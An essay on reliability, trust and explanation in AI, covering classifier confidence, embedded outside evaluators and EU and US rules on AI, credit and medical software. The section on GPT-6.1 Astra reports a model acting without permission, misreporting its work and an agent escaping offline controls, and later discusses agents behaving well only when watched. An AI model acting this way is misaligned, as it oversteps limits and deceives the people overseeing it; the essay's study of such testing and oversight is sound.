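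Whether this works depends on the second number. One candidate they mention is the F1 score, which combines a classifier's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct. The classifier with 90% sensitivity whose flags were right only one time in twelve has an F1 score of about 0.15. But a radiologist needs a signal about the individual scan to know which flag to doubt, and the F1 score is the same for every scan in the set.

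It also has to separate right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 scans right and marks each output "sure" or "unsure". It gets 78 of the 80 sure ones right and 12 of the 20 unsure ones. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time could accept the sure outputs and judge the rest herself. She would get 78 + 16 = 94 scans right, more than she or the classifier would alone. But if the unsure scans are harder for her too, and she gets only 12 of them right, the total is 90, the same as the classifier alone.

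The signal must stay accurate when conditions change, or it will mislead people when they need it most. A confidence score tuned on scans from the old X-ray machines might stay at 95% on scans from the new ones while the model's accuracy dropped to 70%. People must also act on the signal. Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, which Dorsch and Deroy cite, only weakly suggests that they do, because the model's overall accuracy had more influence than its confidence.

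Finally, the signal has to be about the outcome that matters. The Allegheny tool predicts whether the services will be involved with a family, which depends partly on what screeners decide. Its predictions could be confident and correct without reliably indicating whether a child is in danger.

### Deliberating and not questioning

Dorsch and Deroy want users to study explanations and have no interest in making them trust the machine. Much official guidance asks for both. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2023, argues that this is impossible:

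1. Explanations serve their purpose only if decision-makers monitor the system and think critically about what the explanations contain.
2. To trust a system is to be disposed to put questions about its reliability out of one's mind.
3. Nobody can take both attitudes to the same system at once.
4. So a policy that asks decision-makers for both can't succeed.

The second premise comes from Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. The argument requires only that people can take the same attitude to an AI system as they take to people they trust, not that the system really can be trusted. They may also take this attitude to the whole arrangement around the system, including its engineers.

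A common view is that explanations lead people to trust a system, and trust leads them to accept it. But if doctors stop reading explanations once they trust the system, a campaign to build trust this way would defeat itself. According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), studies suggest that people don't pay careful attention to the reasons given with a recommendation in the first place.

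Someone could avoid this conclusion by defining trust as appropriate reliance, as many experimenters do. Then a doctor who trusted a system would question it whenever she had reason to. But under any definition, a hospital that counts on the time its doctors save by not checking the system can't also rely on them to catch the errors that checking would reveal.

A better reply, which the paper itself suggests, is to give trust and deliberation to different parties. A hospital's engineers and a senior radiologist could examine explanations for a sample of scans each month, while the other radiologists simply used the classifier. The paper also notes that explanations can help investigators after a malfunction, even if the doctors had stopped reading them long before.

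The hospital could also divide the tasks over time. Its radiologists might check every explanation for the first three months, then stop, and start again if the recall rate rose above an agreed limit or the manufacturer updated the software. This respects the third premise, since nobody has to question and not question at once. But a fault that doesn't affect the recall rate could go unnoticed for a long time. Under either division, most radiologists would also depend on colleagues whose work they don't see.

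### Reliable for whom?

Suppose an insurer builds a system to predict which customers won't appeal if it refuses their claims. The system is right 98% of the time, in every region and every year, and its confidence scores are accurate. It meets every condition discussed so far, but customers lose more money as it becomes more reliable, because the insurer can use it to choose which claims to refuse.

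Dorsch and Deroy see it as an advantage that competence has nothing to do with morality, and they note that someone can be a perfectly competent liar. This separation also means that reliability is worth pursuing only once somebody has chosen a task worth doing. A regulator could require the insurer to build a system that finds valid claims, and then reliability would help customers. But the regulator could not derive that requirement from any measurement of the first system, and would have to judge what insurers owe their customers.

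### GPT-6.1 Astra

A second objection, made in a published reply to Dorsch and Deroy, is that a system's record on tested tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform in new situations. A system never receives exactly the same data twice, so someone has to judge whether the earlier results still apply. This judgment is harder with a general-purpose language model, because people use it for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

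OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful test of this objection. The company had planned to release the model in October for demanding work with little human help. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of an interview in *The Wall Street Journal*, says it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing such work. But in tests it was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

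The objection is right about records of completed tasks. Suppose a hospital gives an agent 100 tasks, ten of which it can finish only by using an account it has no permission to use. An agent that stays within its limits can finish at most 90, while one that ignores them can finish all 100, so the worse agent looks better on completion rates alone. Jain described a similar trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being "lazy" when it meets an obstacle.

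However, tests found the problem before the public had the model. People can measure whether an agent asks permission and whether its report matches the log of its actions. So the case shows that a narrow record is misleading, but not that all testing is hopeless.

An incident with another OpenAI model supports the objection better. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Good past results would not have helped much, because the agent used a route that its controls didn't cover. The monitoring did help, although the agent had hours in which it could have done something worse.

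### Trust in the testers

A hospital can check a classifier's flags against its own biopsy results. Few users of GPT-6.1 Astra could have tested whether it stayed within its limits, and the press accounts of Jain's interview give no failure rates, so users would have had to take OpenAI's word. The company's willingness to give up a planned release is some evidence that it takes its tests seriously, but outsiders can't tell how close the models it did release came to failing.

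So people who want reliability still have to trust whoever measures and reports it. That September, Anthropic committed itself to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do likewise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. Some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release. Others depend on its procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. (Apollo, which tests AI models, has an interest here, because it wants to become an embedded evaluator itself.)

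On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

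Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. By mid-October, Anthropic had put its pledge into practice with one evaluator, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise.

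Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get rotating teams of examiners and six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory. A more basic difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while banks don't choose their regulators.

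The third objection is therefore correct, but it isn't a reason to give up on reliability. In a lecture text the University of Cambridge has put online, O'Neill says there is no complete answer to who will guard the guardians. We need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. Embedded evaluators can move some of that trust to people about whom the public can ask useful questions. For example, Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, and outsiders can check whether METR does.

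O'Neill also describes a shop that takes back socks without asking why. She trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her. A company that gives up its veto over a critical report makes itself vulnerable in a similar way, though it keeps some protection by choosing the critic and retaining a right to redact.

In her work on auditing, O'Neill also says that systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Medical consent forms often fail to provide such evidence, because patients can't understand the pages they sign. METR's reports could improve Anthropic's conduct and still leave a hospital manager unable to tell whether to let Claude, the company's AI model, manage appointments.

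### A wider notion of reliability

One response to all three objections is to widen the notion of reliability. If a reliable system must produce acceptable outputs as well as correct ones, an agent that exceeds its permissions to finish its work is unreliable, and so is one that misreports what it did. The insurer's system would also be unreliable if its task included serving the customer.

This wider notion helps with the first objection, though somebody has to decide what is acceptable. *The epistemologies of trust*, a paper from George Washington University, finds four worldviews behind talk of trustworthy AI. In one, trust is a matter of measurement, and in another it is tied to power. A wider list of things to measure would satisfy people who hold the first view, but people who hold the second would ask who wrote the list. For the second objection, the wider notion gives testers more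 to look for, but they still can't foresee every situation. It doesn't help with the third, because users can't check an agent's respect for limits any more than they can check its accuracy.

The wider notion of reliability may also seem to be the same thing as trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp call a system trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to do what it ought to do, which is very close to that notion. *Keep Trusting*, an article that defends talk of trustworthy AI, proposes reserving the term for the ethical and value-laden aspects of how people design and use these systems. Dorsch and Deroy propose the opposite rule, that people should say "trustworthy" only when they mean something more than "reliable". Their rule seems better for public communication, since a hospital learns more from "it stays within its permissions" than from "it is trustworthy".

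But calling the aim reliability doesn't remove every difficulty. Two agents could have identical, perfect test records even though one stays within its limits everywhere and the other does so only when it detects that someone is watching. Dorsch and Deroy define reliability to include success in relevant situations that haven't occurred, so the second agent is unreliable by their definition. But the test records provide no evidence of which agent is the unreliable one.

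With a person, we would ask about character here, as with the partner who has never cut hair. The nearest question for an agent is what keeps it within its limits, and whether that would still work if nobody were watching. Researchers can investigate this without deciding whether the agent has goodwill, but they are effectively asking about the agent's reasons, and to that extent trustworthiness is relevant again. Until they can answer the question, a hospital can ask O'Neill's "To do what?" and give an agent only the permissions it needs for work that staff can check or undo.

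## What laws and standards ask for

Laws already require some explanations and some proof of performance, so hospitals and banks can't decide all of this for themselves. Most of these laws give explanations and proof of performance to different people. Someone a bank turns down gets reasons, while test results go to the organisation that uses the system or to a regulator. American law on medical software is different because it lets a manufacturer avoid official review if doctors get enough information to check the software's recommendations themselves.

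### The European guidelines and the AI Act

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, whose title Ryan objects to. Its seven requirements include technical robustness, which covers accuracy and reliability, and transparency, which covers explainability. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output. For these "black box" cases it suggested other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can follow and telling people what the system can and can't do.

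The group thought a system needs more explanation when a wrong output would do more harm. But the risk of greater harm is also a reason to choose the more accurate system. The guidelines mention that explainability and accuracy may conflict, but don't say which should take priority.

The AI Act of 2024 is binding. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are of two kinds: systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and systems in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Four of its articles divide explanation and performance as follows:

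| Article | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its outputs |
| 14 | The people who oversee it | The means to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, overrule it and stop it |
| 15 | Everyone who depends on it | An "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life |
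| 86 | A person whom a decision significantly affects | A clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and Article 13 doesn't require an explanation of every output. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers most of the listed uses but not medical devices as such. Under the Act, a woman could therefore ask for an explanation if a bank refused her a loan, but not if a clinic recalled her because of a scan classifier, though she could still question her doctor. The British citizens' juries made a similar distinction between medicine and hiring.

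Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply. They were due to cover the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is less clear whether the amendment also postponed Article 86, which is in a different chapter. If it didn't, the right has existed since August 2026, though a bank might argue that it can't apply before the other rules on high-risk systems do.

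### The €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives Europeans a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what that explanation must contain.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit as inadequate. When she asked how the assessment worked, the firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law, and a second court then had to decide what the firm must tell her.

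That court's expert wanted the firm to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead requires the firm to explain, briefly and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if the system is complex. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. It may be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

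Suppose a firm requires a score of 500 and a woman scores 480. The firm runs its system again with one fact changed and finds that she would have scored 510 had she lived at her address for three years instead of one. The firm can do this even if the system is a black box, and the result is true of the system itself, whereas a surrogate model's weights may not be.

But a firm can choose which change to report. If the system had also used her sex, and would have accepted her if she were a man, the statement about her address would still be true. The requirement to make clear which personal data the system used is therefore an important protection. If the firm disclosed both the data and the change, the applicant who spent a year caring for her mother could learn that the gap in her earnings had counted against her, and object.

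The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but the woman may be unable to check whether her explanation is faithful. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum. She gets an explanation she can use, but if the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The ruling forbids blanket exclusions like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access to trade secrets.

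A company can't necessarily avoid these duties by buying its scores from someone else. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in the earlier *SCHUFA* case that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

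In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused credit applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must tell her so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is a sufficient reason, so the applicant may never learn how long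 she needed to have lived at her address. The Austrian woman could learn more from a statement of how her result would have changed with different data.

The CFPB accepts various ways of picking the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose she scores 55 and needs 70:

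| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Credit history | 30 | 32 | 33 |

She falls furthest short on length of residence (by 10 points) when compared with people who just passed, and on income (by 15 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, but she might respond to them differently. The "main reason" therefore depends partly on the comparison, even for a model that anyone can read.

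These methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the lender needs a post hoc method and some evidence that the method is faithful. A 2022 circular from the bureau, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, states that lenders must give precise reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) states that lenders using AI must not choose reasons from the bureau's sample forms unless these reflect the real reasons.

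The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed some helpful advice, but a lender that uses a black-box model must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B.

A later change may matter more. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulation has not included the "effects test" since 21 July 2026. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. None of the changes Cooley lists affects refusal notices, so an applicant can still learn which factors counted against her. But it is now harder to use this regulation against a model whose refusals fall mostly on one group, and individual reasons don't reveal such a pattern, as the example of the insurer and the two towns showed.

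American housing finance rules also require evidence of performance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and are exposed to thousands of loans, must validate the credit-score models they use. While applicants are given reasons, a rule from the companies' regulator, the FHFA (2019), requires the companies to consider statistical evidence of a model's reliability, accuracy and record of predicting defaults.

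### Medical software that doctors can check

In the United States, a program that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. But in 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a program has to meet four conditions:

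1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

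The requirement for independent review lets explanation substitute for official validation. If a program is a device, the FDA can demand evidence before it goes on sale. This need not be a clinical trial, since many devices qualify by being similar enough to one already on the market. If the program is exempt, the agency doesn't review it, and the doctor is responsible for catching a bad recommendation.

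To make this possible, the FDA recommends telling the doctor in plain language how the program works, which patients supplied the data, and how it performed in clinical studies. The program should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the current patient's record. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatment options for kidney failure by matching the patient's records to practice guidelines, and a doctor who doubts an option can look at the guideline.

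The exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review anything. The FDA also notes that overreliance, which it calls *automation bias*, is worse when people are in a hurry. The agency would continue to regulate a program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, but it wouldn't enforce device rules on a similar program that predicts future heart problems in general. A sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours presumably wouldn't be exempt either. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for still not defining "time-critical".

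The 2026 guidance relaxed a restriction on programs that give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Previously, such a program would have counted as a device. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Staff explained in the town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that the conditions themselves have not changed.

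This relaxation makes the doctor's review more important, but doctors can miss errors that are in plain view, as they did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. (The models in that study analysed images, so they wouldn't have been exempt.) The legal test is whether the software is meant to enable review, not how many errors doctors catch.

The exemption is therefore easier to defend for a program that matches patients to guidelines, which a doctor can check quickly, than for one that writes a paragraph of reasons for its treatment plan. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their method of letting doctors review recommendations works. A good test would include wrong recommendations. If doctors reject only three of every ten wrong ones, their review can't adequately replace official validation.

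The scan classifier can't use this exemption however well it explains itself, because it analyses images.

### Reliability first in two standards

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics, including "explainable and interpretable".

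A reliable system is valid only if it also meets the requirements of its intended use. A sepsis model could predict billing codes consistently in every hospital and still be invalid for deciding whom to treat. Putting validity and reliability first makes sense because explaining a bad prediction doesn't improve it. But although both are necessary, they aren't sufficient, and the framework tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to how they use a system. The organisation receives the results, and the framework doesn't give a refused applicant the right to see them.

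The UK Ministry of Defence prefers the word "dependable". Its 2024 directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Under another principle, "understanding", a soldier may need to know what the system is for, where it shouldn't be used, how well it performs and how it can fail, depending on his job. He doesn't have to be able to explain each output. The ministry accepts some black boxes that are hard to explain fully, provided people can audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those responsible for it. If software picks out vehicles in drone footage, the operator should know whether anyone has tested it on footage of snow. The people in the vehicles get no explanation and can't appeal, so the evidence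 has to satisfy someone on the operator's side who will be accountable for mistakes.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The ministry's choice of "dependable" avoids a criticism that Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt made of the AI Act while it was still a draft. Their argument, in the journal *Regulation & Governance*, is roughly this:

1. The EU wants AI to be trustworthy so that citizens will trust it and use it.
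2. The Act treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
3. Experts and manufacturers largely decide which risks are acceptable.
4. Whether citizens trust a system depends on much else, including the institution that uses it.
5. So the Act may fail to produce trust, or produce trust that the systems don't deserve.

The final Act supports the second and third steps. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining ones are "judged to be acceptable". For most of the listed uses, including credit assessment, the provider also checks its own compliance without an outside body. A company might decide, without consulting any potential applicants, that wrongly refusing credit to 40 in every 1,000 is acceptable.

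One reply is that a law can control risks, for example by having inspectors check whether a bank tested its system, but it can't make the public trust that system. If lawmakers deleted the word "trustworthy" from the Act, every duty in it would remain. O'Neill would add that more trust isn't a good aim.

This answers the complaint that the Act may not produce trust, but not the complaint about who decides which risks are acceptable. A lender may accept a risk because it would lose only a little business, while the applicant could lose a home. The remedy is to have someone other than the provider judge the risk, as the EU already requires for many medical devices. Article 86 helps a little, because an applicant who learns why a bank refused her can object, but only after the bank has used the system on her.

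### Which demand suits which setting

There are good reasons for much of the pattern in these rules, though nobody planned it, since the rules developed separately. Lawmakers may also simply have been slow to give patients rights that borrowers already have.

One consideration is whether anyone finds out that a decision was wrong. If a clinic follows the women it screens, it eventually learns about most of the cancers its classifier missed, and biopsies show which of the classifier's positive results were false. A bank learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have, so it has the least evidence about the decisions people complain about. An applicant who knows why she was refused can point out that a debt isn't hers, which gives the bank evidence that its statistics lack.

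The recipient must also be able to use the explanation. A borrower knows her own income and address, so she can correct errors in them or change her plans. A patient gains more from a regulator who demands good results, because she can't correct the pixels in her scan. A doctor can use an explanation if it leads to something she can check and she has time to check it, which is roughly the distinction the FDA makes.

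Explaining a decision to the person it affects can't prevent mistakes if that person can't respond, as with a military target. Preventing them then depends on testing and on whoever authorised the system's use.

Many settings need both explanations and evidence of accuracy. In mortgage lending, applicants already get reasons for decisions, and the companies that buy the loans get default statistics. Kidney allocation probably should have both too. A hospital can measure how long transplant patients live, but it can't observe how long a patient it passed over would have lived with the same kidney. If that patient is given reasons, he may also be able to point out an error in his record.
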